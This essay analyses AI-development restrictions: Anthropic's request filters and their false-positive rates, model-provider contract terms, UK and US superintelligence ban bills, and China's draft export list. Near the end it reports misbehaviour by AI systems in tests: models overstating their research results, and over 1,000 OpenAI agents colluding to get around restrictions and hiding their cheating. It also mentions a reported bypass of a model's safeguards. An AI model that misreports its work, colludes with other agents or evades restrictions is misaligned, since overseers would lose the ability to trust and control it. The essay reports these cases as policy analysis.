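Suppose customers send 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is for frontier development. That makes 1,000 frontier requests and 9,999,000 others. If a filter catches 90% of the frontier requests and wrongly flags 0.02% of the others, it flags 900 requests correctly and about 2,000 incorrectly. The filter flags about 2,900 requests in total, or 0.03% of traffic, and about 31% of those flags are correct.

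If a filter wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 harmless requests, about two-thirds of the requests it flags could still be harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber the requests it is meant to catch.

The table compares this example with two other invented filters.

| Filter, for 10 million requests | Frontier requests | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of traffic flagged | Share of flags that are right |
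|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 0.03% | 31% |
| More frontier work and fewer errors | 2,500 | 2,250 | 650 | 0.03% | 78% |
| A wider net | 1,000 | 950 | 20,000 | 0.21% | 4.5% |

The first two filters both flag 0.03% of traffic, so readers can't tell them apart from that figure alone. They would need Anthropic to publish how many of a random sample of flagged requests were actually for frontier development. People would also have to agree on what counts as frontier development, and Anthropic has published examples but no definition.

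The third filter catches 50 more frontier requests than the first but raises 18,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer might reasonably accept the third filter if a missed request could help someone build a dangerous system and a false alarm only means that a slightly weaker model answers.

The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long project. With an error rate of 0.02%, an engineer who sends 500 harmless requests has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who writes web pages may never see a false alarm, while someone who maintains a library for synchronising machines may see them every day.

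### Visible and silent errors

Anthropic explained that it chose a silent safeguard to make fewer mistakes. In its fullest statement, which Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that a notice shows people which requests a filter catches, so those who want to evade it can learn from each attempt. A visible filter therefore has to cover a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones, to stay effective. A silent filter reveals less, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and finish it sooner.

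The silent safeguard may well have given most customers better answers, as Mowshowitz concedes, but silent mistakes are much harder to correct. Suppose a student asks Fable to write the training code for a new method, and the safeguard wrongly weakens the answer. The code runs, but the model it trains is poor. The student may conclude that the method doesn't work, and even publish that result. If Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 with a notice, the student would at least have known that a weaker model wrote the code.

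Silent mistakes also affect people whose requests the filter never touches. They can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so every disappointing answer about machine learning becomes suspect. Mowshowitz argues that if the safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests but people worry about it on 3% of them, the worry does more damage than a visible filter that acts ten times as often. The figures are illustrative, but the early reaction supports the argument. Many people online were confident that the true rate was much higher than 0.03%, and Anthropic could not easily prove them wrong because the safeguard was designed to leave no trace.

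Users can report a filter's mistake when they can see it. On 10 June, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the biology filter switched the conversation to Opus. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. In June the filter covered most questions about biology and chemistry. After an update in August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described it as covering a narrower range of "dual-use" requests, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic asked users to report mistakes by the AI development filter in the same way, which they could not have done when they weren't notified that it had acted.

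One forum user reported a switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. This suggests that a false alarm can do little harm, at least for work that the older model does well.

Notices also help outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Fable stayed at or near the top overall when Opus answered in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A silent safeguard would have prevented this comparison for the questions it affected, because testers would have recorded weakened answers as Fable's best answers.

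### The security filter and routine coding

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government separately applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's security safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

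By then Anthropic had trained a new security classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Some of the errors that engineers find and fix when debugging are security flaws, so an engineer who asks why a program crashes may sound much like someone looking for a way to attack it.

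Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filter will then probably reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for its earlier models.

A safety margin deliberately covers more than the restriction is meant to stop. A legislator could hardly defend one in a criminal law, because it would mean punishing people whose conduct was probably harmless. A company can defend one more easily when the consequence is that an older model answers the request.

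Anthropic also defined "false positive" in two ways. In the June post, it counted harmless requests in the margin as false positives. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, it reserved the term for requests that a classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic chose to block as a precaution is not a false positive, though the engineer who made it may still have to switch models. The company reported that Fable 5.1's security safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still block "some benign or borderline uses".

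Fable 5.1 also let all users look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic still restricted writing exploits. For the fifth test project, a tool that finds security flaws, this gives roughly the same result as the 2013 rules on intrusion software.

### The wording in December

By December, the fourth safeguard applied to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes it as covering "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". The examples are now "distributed training infrastructure, ML accelerator design, and kernel development for certain non-standard chips".

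| | Launch, 9 June | Revised system card, 11 June | Help page, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
| Flagged requests | Fable gives a weaker answer | Opus 4.8 answers in Anthropic's apps; the API refuses by default | Opus 5 answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
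| Notice to the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of traffic affected | About 0.03% | None | None |

The examples no longer include pretraining pipelines, but they now include kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy operations on a chip. The earlier and current lists are only illustrations, so Anthropic may still flag some requests about pretraining pipelines. But someone writing an ordinary data loader has less reason to expect a flag than in June.

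Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard chips", but its June statement about adversaries' chips suggests that it mainly means Chinese accelerators. If so, this is the easiest of the three examples to apply, because code for a particular chip usually contains instructions or library names that a classifier can detect. A classifier can't determine the size of a future training run from a data loader. The restriction would allow a FlashAttention kernel for an Nvidia GPU but not the same algorithm written for a restricted chip.

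The phrase could still cover harmless work, such as writing kernels for a highly non-standard experimental chip that a university has designed for weather models. It would also miss some work that Anthropic may want to restrict. DeepSeek did its communication work on the H800, an ordinary Nvidia product apart from its slower links, so the kernel example would probably not cover that work, though the example of distributed training infrastructure probably would.

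The rest of the five test projects come out unevenly:

- A faster optimiser, such as Muon, matches none of the December examples, although it is more specific to AI than most of the work they describe. Anthropic might still treat it as frontier LLM development.
- A compiler for faster matrix code seems safe if it targets common GPUs, but not if it targets one of the unnamed chips.
- A library that synchronises thousands of machines is the riskiest, since it closely resembles distributed training infrastructure even if a weather service wrote it.
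- A processor with more memory bandwidth is at risk if the classifier takes it for an AI accelerator.

The examples in the December list are also all hardware or the software closest to it. They leave out reward design and data selection, which probably account for a large part of recent progress. The list therefore fits Anthropic's concern about foreign chips better than its concern about the overall pace of AI development.

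The filter has one advantage over an official who reads finished code. According to the help page, it checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and notes from earlier conversations. If an engineer's files are full of wind speeds and air pressures, a classifier could in principle use them to recognise a weather program. But the extra material can also cause errors, and Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. At the Swiss supercomputing centre, where staff worked on both weather forecasts and the Apertus language model, a folder might contain code for both.

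A wrong flag has modest consequences for the user. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for requests that the AI development filter blocks before Fable has produced anything, but not for security requests blocked at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology, distillation and frontier LLM development are "the categories where our false positive rates are lowest as of September 2026".

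That statement may well be true, but a low false positive rate does not show how often a flag is correct. In the invented example, the filter had a false positive rate of only 0.02%, yet about 69% of its flags were wrong. Security questions are presumably far more common than requests to build a frontier model, so the security filter could have a higher false positive rate and still be right more often when it flags something. Anthropic has not published the rates, and "lowest" is only a comparison with its other filters.

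### Contracts against competing models

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that bans on using a model to create competing AI systems are standard in the industry. OpenAI and Google have similar terms, but the wording differs in ways that matter for ordinary engineers.

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop anything that competes with the company's own services, and they list developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as part of this ban. The terms introduce that phrase with "including", which suggests that it covers only models that compete with Anthropic. Read literally, the phrase could also cover a hospital that uses Claude to help write a program for reading scans. The narrower meaning is more plausible, since Anthropic sells Claude to many people who do machine learning.

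OpenAI's terms of use, as of 2025, prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, a rule focused on what the customer does with the answers. Its 2023 business terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. The hospital could therefore have used OpenAI's output to train a program that sorts its own patient records. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API prohibited using the service to develop competing models, which covers help with programming as well as training on the answers.

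All three contracts depend mainly on whether the customer's product competes with the company's. Anthropic's filter depends on the subject of the request, so the contracts and the filter often lead to different results. A weather engineer who asks Fable to improve a network library is not building a competing model, even if a rival laboratory later adopts the library, but the filter might flag the request. An employee of that rival who asks Fable to clean up a script for scheduling staff interviews would probably get full help, although the contract, if read strictly, might treat this as work on a competing product.

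To enforce a contract, the company has to know who its customers are and what they are building. It can close an account or sue an American rival, but neither has much effect on someone abroad who signed up under a false name, which is the practical case for a filter that screens requests. Companies usually spare legitimate users by verifying them, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its help page mentions no equivalent for AI development, so an engineer whose harmless work keeps triggering that filter can only send feedback or use Opus.

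## Bills to ban superintelligence, September 2026

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills define it by what a system can do, whereas MIRI's draft treaty concentrated on computation and research topics. People whose work falls under the bills' definitions could go to prison. By comparison, an engineer whose request is wrongly flagged by Anthropic's filter gets a refusal or an answer from an older model.

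Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the British bill on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

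The bill Sobel introduced seems close to ControlAI's draft of May 2026, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes wording from the bill's definition of superintelligence that matches the draft except for "capability" in place of "capabilities". The report also describes limits on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a global ban, all of which are in the draft. The more detailed clauses below come from the draft and could have changed by September.

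### Superintelligence without a measure of intelligence

The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This definition excludes a thermostat but includes a spam filter that learns from its user's choices. It might also include a compiler that tries many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, since the developers specified the search but not the result.

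An AI system counts as a superintelligence if it could seriously harm British national security because it has the capability to disable, replace, get around or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no comparison with human intelligence, so an adaptive program that could only disable military networks might qualify. A system that outperformed every living scientist would qualify only if it also had that capability.

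Sobel had earlier backed a narrower definition. It covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The bill requires neither autonomy nor escape from oversight, so it could cover a cyberweapon that a foreign army fully controls.

Nobody can test a system for these capabilities before it exists. The draft deals with this partly by making recklessness a crime. Developers would commit an offence if they failed to consider a substantial risk that their work could produce or facilitate a superintelligence, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

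### Precursor resources and skills

The draft also restricts precursors to superintelligence. The government would have to list computing capacity as a "precursor resource" if it comes from devices "designed or configured primarily for the purpose of accelerating artificial intelligence workloads". Because of the word "configured", whether a device counts depends partly on its use. If a British centre moved nodes between weather forecasting and machine learning by changing a label, as the Swiss centre does, a node could count as a precursor resource for only part of a day. A regulator could also decide that the chips were designed primarily for AI, and the nodes would then count even while forecasting weather.

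A mistake here would mostly create unnecessary paperwork. The draft sets no cap on computing. Suppliers that the government designates would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets, and what it is for, if they know. All suppliers would have to report suspected offences.

The draft attaches more serious consequences to work on four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. It treats a person who deliberately works towards a "material improvement" in one of these skills as facilitating superintelligence, and that person could get a life sentence. The AI has to be able to use the skill "independently", meaning with little or no real human control.

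The category of high-risk technology is very broad. It covers the ability to design or buy technologies that pose a substantial risk to public safety, and its examples include vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm". Any delivery van can cause physical harm, so a manufacturer that trained a model to design vans autonomously would have to argue that a van's risk to the public isn't substantial.

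An improvement is material if an expert would consider it meaningful on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The government could name tests and thresholds, but the results would not be conclusive. A developer could run such tests on checkpoints during training and stop the run if the scores rose too far. The tests would give some warning during a run but little before it started.

One clause addresses the overlap with ordinary work more directly than anything in the chip rules or the MIRI treaty. It would oblige the government to require developers to identify and manage abilities that aren't precursor skills but could improve one through "shared techniques, knowledge representations, or underlying competencies". Programming is an obvious example, because a model that learns to trace how a program uses memory in order to fix crashes also learns where an attacker might get in.

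The effect depends on what "management" means, which the draft leaves to the Home Secretary. Management could mean testing a model's hacking ability after each round of training on programming, which some developers already do. It could also mean limiting how well the model learns to program, which would affect every customer who uses it to write software.

The bill does limit which precautions the Home Secretary can require, though. Before requiring any, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a written assessment that links each precaution to a specific threat and gives reasons for believing that they restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. If these rules were applied properly, the maker of a spam filter would have almost nothing to do. But the limits apply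 only to the precautions, and the bill's offences have no proportionality clause.

### Automated AI research as a crime

The draft's most unusual category is the "precursor accelerant", a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The government would have to list one objective, "automated AI research and development", and could add others with Parliament's approval. Intentionally pursuing a listed objective would be a crime, with the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence.

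Automated AI research means enabling AI systems to do AI research and development "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". The examples include:

- choosing hypotheses, designs and training methods
- building, training and testing AI systems or their components
- producing training data and changing how a system is rewarded
- running "end-to-end artificial intelligence research or engineering workflows"
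- designing, optimising or making hardware and compute infrastructure "primarily intended for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems".

None of this is limited to frontier models, because "AI system" keeps its broad meaning. A hospital that sets up an agent to find the best network for reading scans is also automating AI research. The payments company Klarna was probably doing so too when it used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models.

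AlphaEvolve does several of the things on the list, such as optimising kernels and chip circuits. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the draft applies wherever a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. The company could therefore have to change how it uses the system, depending on how a court interpreted "material autonomy".

A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and those choices were not "specified or approved by a natural person in advance of each material stage". A developer could therefore stay within the law by having someone approve the plan before each stage.

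But the draft doesn't define "stage." Suppose a program tests 10,000 versions of a kernel overnight. If choosing the goal and the search method is one stage, an engineer can approve it before going home. If each version is a stage, an engineer spending 30 seconds on each would need about 83 hours to approve them all. The first definition would let a company automate most of its research by approving broad plans, while the second would ban a common way of speeding up code for AI.

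The draft also may not require the approval of research plans to be meaningful. It disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement only in the section on precursor skills. A laboratory could therefore try hiring people to approve plans that they don't understand. A court might reject this, but the drafters could prevent the argument by extending the rule to approvals.

Even so, this test has an advantage over most of the others because engineers can apply it before training begins, without predicting how capable the resulting system will be. They already know whether they are trying to automate AI research and whether a person will approve the plans.

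### No defence for side projects

A person charged with intentionally developing or facilitating a superintelligence could not use the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would not be defences either.

This is less drastic for most engineers than it sounds, because the prosecution would still have to show that the work was designed to develop or facilitate a superintelligence. An engineer who fixed a network library for a weather service would not have designed the work for that purpose, even if an AI laboratory later adopted the fix.

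A climate scientist who built an agent to invent better neural networks for forecasting would be in a much worse position. The draft counts automated AI research as facilitation whatever its further purpose, so the forecasts would not be a defence. The clause prevents a company from presenting an attempt at superintelligence as a general scientific tool, a gap tsvibt had pointed out in bans based on purpose, but it also denies that defence to people who really are building scientific tools.

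The rule on recklessness might apply more widely. It presumes a substantial risk if someone's work is "materially connected with" a material improvement in a precursor skill. An engineer's work on a faster network library could have such a connection to a model that is better at hacking. The engineer would still be guilty only if they had treated the risk unreasonably, but might have to explain in court what they had considered.

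The draft gives individuals another defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The library's author could probably show the first two, but it isn't obvious what steps they could take to avoid contributing to an offence when the library is public. The government would also have to set up a scheme to protect people who report accidental results.

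### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in March, announced the American bill with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September. He released its text on 23 September, with a definition that had changed since the announcement.

The original summary in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to have them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally means something beyond artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. With the word "match", the ban would therefore have covered artificial general intelligence as well.

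By 23 September, the test for banning a system was whether it exceeded human cognitive ability, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test as beating human performance in "most domains or tasks". Both versions would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

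The change narrows the ban, but a developer would still need to know which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a regulator chose 100 tasks, and a model beat the average adult on 80 of them and the best human expert on 30. The model would exceed human performance on most tasks if the standard were the average adult, but not if it were the best expert. The result also depends on which tasks the regulator chose. If half of them involved physical skills or long personal relationships, a model could be better than any human mathematician or programmer and still not exceed human performance on most tasks.

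The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which the official summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. That is about a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. The European Union uses the same threshold, but developers that cross it only take on extra duties, while the American bill would make them stop. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket.

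The larger Apertus model would have been under the limit, while Meta's Llama 3 405B used nearly four times that amount of computation. An engineer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed the limit, which isn't possible with either definition of superintelligence. But the limit has the same weaknesses as other limits on computation.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a slow Congress or an unwilling president could extend it for years by failing to staff the department. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

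The bill also refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described the bill as banning systems with these characteristics. Stan, using the official summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

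The announcement on 3 September was similarly ambiguous. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed systems that subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. The accompanying summary said only that the new agency would supervise the removal of such capabilities. A developer who finds deception in a model has to fix the model if deception is treated as a warning sign, but has already built something illegal if it is grounds for a ban.

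### A compiler agent and a security tool

The table applies both bills to two projects. The American column uses the stricter reading, in which the precursor characteristics are grounds for a ban.

| Project | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent writes a compiler and an engineer approves each stage | Lawful | Lawful |
| The same agent writes a compiler for AI chips without approval | Possibly automated AI research | Lawful, unless the agent counts as modifying its own functions |
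| A tool finds security flaws and reports them | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Someone trains a tool to break into systems on its own | A crime, if the improvement is material | Lawful below 10²⁵ operations, unless the tool deceives people |

The compiler's purpose matters under the British draft. A compiler for ordinary processors is not AI infrastructure, so an agent can write it alone. A machine-learning compiler such as XLA is probably "primarily intended" for AI, even if a given improvement to it was made for a fluid simulation. An agent that rewrote part of XLA overnight could therefore be doing AI development as the draft defines it.

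It is less clear who would have committed the crime. The forbidden objective is to *enable* AI systems to do AI research, which fits the agent's maker better than an engineer who gave the agent a task. But most makers sell such agents as general programmers, and a good one can write a training program as easily as a payroll system. To convict the maker, a prosecutor would need evidence that automating AI research was one of its aims. Leading laboratories discuss that aim openly, so the evidence would be easiest to find against the companies the drafters are most worried about.

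The pause in the American bill doesn't apply to the compiler, because the engineer is using a model, not training one. The only part of the bill that might apply is the phrase about self-modification, since an agent whose own model runs on code from that compiler has made itself faster. Most people would probably not call this a change to the agent's functions, but the phrase needs a definition.

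The British draft could treat the security tool very differently depending on what the tool does. It defines the attacking skill as the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to computer systems. A tool that only reports flaws doesn't gain access, although its skill at finding them might need "management" as a related ability. A tool that writes and runs its own exploits could use them against a system without the owner's consent, even if its makers only used it with permission. Keeping a human in charge would not take the tool outside the definition, since the test is whether it *could* work alone.

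Someone who trained such a tool to protect hospitals would therefore be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and could not use the intended benefit as a defence. The Wassenaar countries had a similar problem with intrusion software in 2013 and later added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The British draft has neither exception, though its penalties are much heavier than those for most export offences.

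The American bill would not affect most small security tools, although the 3 September summary listed "unauthorized cyberattacks" as a capability that the agency would order removed from frontier systems. The most likely other difficulty is deception. Companies often send their staff fake emails to see who gives away a password, and a tool that writes convincing ones is designed to deceive humans.

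### Measuring automated AI research

To enforce the British rule, officials would have to measure how much AI research a system does and how independently. Evaluators have attempted several related measurements in 2026, but their results are hard to combine.

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

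The speed-up a company gets from AI is a poor measure of how autonomously the AI works. A company's progress would double if AI took over half the work and did it instantly. It would also double if engineers made every decision themselves but used AI to finish each task in half the time. The British draft would criminalize the first company's work but treat the second as an ordinary software business.

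In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested autonomy more directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

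*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These studies suggest at least three ways to decide whether AI does research "to a substantial extent": its share of the labour, the quality of its results, and its effect on the pace of progress. The agents in the Kirgis study did nearly all the labour, but their results were not useful. Epoch AI's best unassisted score was also low, at 15%. AI had already made a large difference to the pace of progress at Anthropic. The British draft's wording fits share of labour best, because it lists running an engineering workflow and does not require success. On that reading, automated AI research was already happening by July 2026.

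Measurement also requires access to a company's records and systems. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. British inspectors would have more power than METR did, because the draft would let them enter premises, read records and test systems without the company watching.

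Anthropic's safety policy handles the uncertainty differently, with a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A company can reasonably adopt a precaution because of a forecast, but a criminal court would want to know what someone had done.

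Tests of automated research could also break the British rule. Epoch AI gave models a goal and let them choose the methods, which is close to what the draft would forbid. A good test often requires building the best agent one can, even if the aim is to measure automated research rather than pursue it. The draft has no express exemption for such tests, and its offences apply to the government too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates companies' models, would need an exemption before it could repeat Epoch AI's experiment without risking an offence.

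### The argument over the bills

The British draft restricts precursors. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* had recommended this approach, pointing out that other laws already apply before any harm occurs. European companies can be fined for poor data security even if nobody breaks in, and American exporters can be liable for sending restricted software abroad without a licence, whatever they intended.

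Both bills also fall short of the precise thresholds the lawyer wanted. The British draft gives no number for any of its skills, and the American bill's only number measures computation. The essay had warned that policymakers would choose whatever was easiest to measure if they were left to write the definition themselves. The penalties come closer to what the lawyer wanted. Both bills include long prison sentences, and the American one adds a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

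Supporters argue mainly that superintelligence is dangerous. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Des Browne, a former defence secretary, makes the same comparison in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the defence think tank RUSI. If this danger is the reason for the bill, its list of precursor skills is odd, because it covers self-improvement, through automated research, but not replication or resistance to shutdown. The government could add both by regulation.

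Sanders and Casar cite a July test in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argue that none has done much to keep that promise. Some employees of AI companies agree with them. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

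These incidents make a good case for some kind of control, but they also support the main objection to the American wording. Del Schlangen argues in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, that the sponsors' own account shows AI already in use has the traits they want to ban (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026)).

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents had tried to hide their cheating, which is deceiving humans in any ordinary sense. Schlangen's objection is strong if the precursor characteristics are grounds for a ban, but much weaker if they only oblige a developer to fix the model. The sponsors could answer most of the objection by clarifying that the characteristics only require a fix.

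Some people who share the sponsors' concern also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start without one. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

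The British government declined to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government said the ban was not the "right approach" but was considering narrower measures on national security. Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to reconsider.

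In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggested where narrower measures might start. It listed gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system and of a legal right to examine models. Sobel's bill contains a version of the power to stop a system. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. Like the secrecy orders on inventions, this power needs less definition in advance because an official decides about a particular system, but it also gives the developer less warning.

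## China's technology list and the dispute over cryptography research, October to December 2026

By December, neither superintelligence bill had become law, and China had drafted export limits, with specific figures, on particular AI technologies. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had privately asked two AI companies to pause their work on one subject.

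### China's draft list

On 16 October China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those under export control. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps). The others concern medicine and solar power. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

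The rules published with the list apply when a Chinese company sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The list would not stop anyone from doing AI research in China. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a magazine article, connects the rules to Manus, which developed an agent in China and then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for at least $2 billion, and in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the two companies to cancel the deal.

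Although the list is a draft, companies already have to use its definitions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, until the final version takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including deals that had started but not finished by 16 October. An engineer whose company is licensing software to a foreign customer therefore needs to know now whether the list covers that software.

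### Limits for models, agents and clusters

Most of the AI entries have numerical limits. The table gives the ones closest to general software, as 荣 describes them.

| Restricted technology | Limits in the draft |
|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top 10 for capability |
| Planning by agents | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the task, and at least 90% success on the subtasks |
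| Cooperation between agents | At least 60 agents at once, at most twice the time one agent would take, and at least 85% consistency |
| Use of tools by agents | At least 200 outside tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more |
| Real-time decisions by agents | All of: at least 20 steps or 10 agents; a delay of at most 200 milliseconds with at least 10 units to control; better results than 90% of people on standard game tests |
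| Computing clusters | Fast links, recovery from failures, scheduling of communication and mixing of chip types, for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators |

The top-10 condition can cover high-performing models that the other two conditions for models miss. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would have fallen well below both numerical thresholds despite performing close to the best closed models of its time, but the ranking would have covered it if it was in the top 10. This is a relative threshold of the kind Sara Hooker favoured, and officials don't have to raise it as models improve. But a developer can't know a model's rank before finishing it, and different tests produce different rankings. A restricted model could also become exportable if competitors released better ones.

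The limits for agents are lower than they look. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its subtasks, its failures are independent, and it can't retry, it will complete a chain of 20 subtasks without a failure only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent could therefore meet the limit for planning while usually failing at the whole job.

These limits also aren't specific to AI development. A travel assistant connected to 200 airlines, hotels and payment services could meet the condition on tools if it nearly always picked the right one. 荣 thinks the condition on real-time decisions, which looks military, could also affect NetEase and Tencent, whose game-playing programs beat nearly all human players. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but officials would review any transfer of the programs' decision-making technology.

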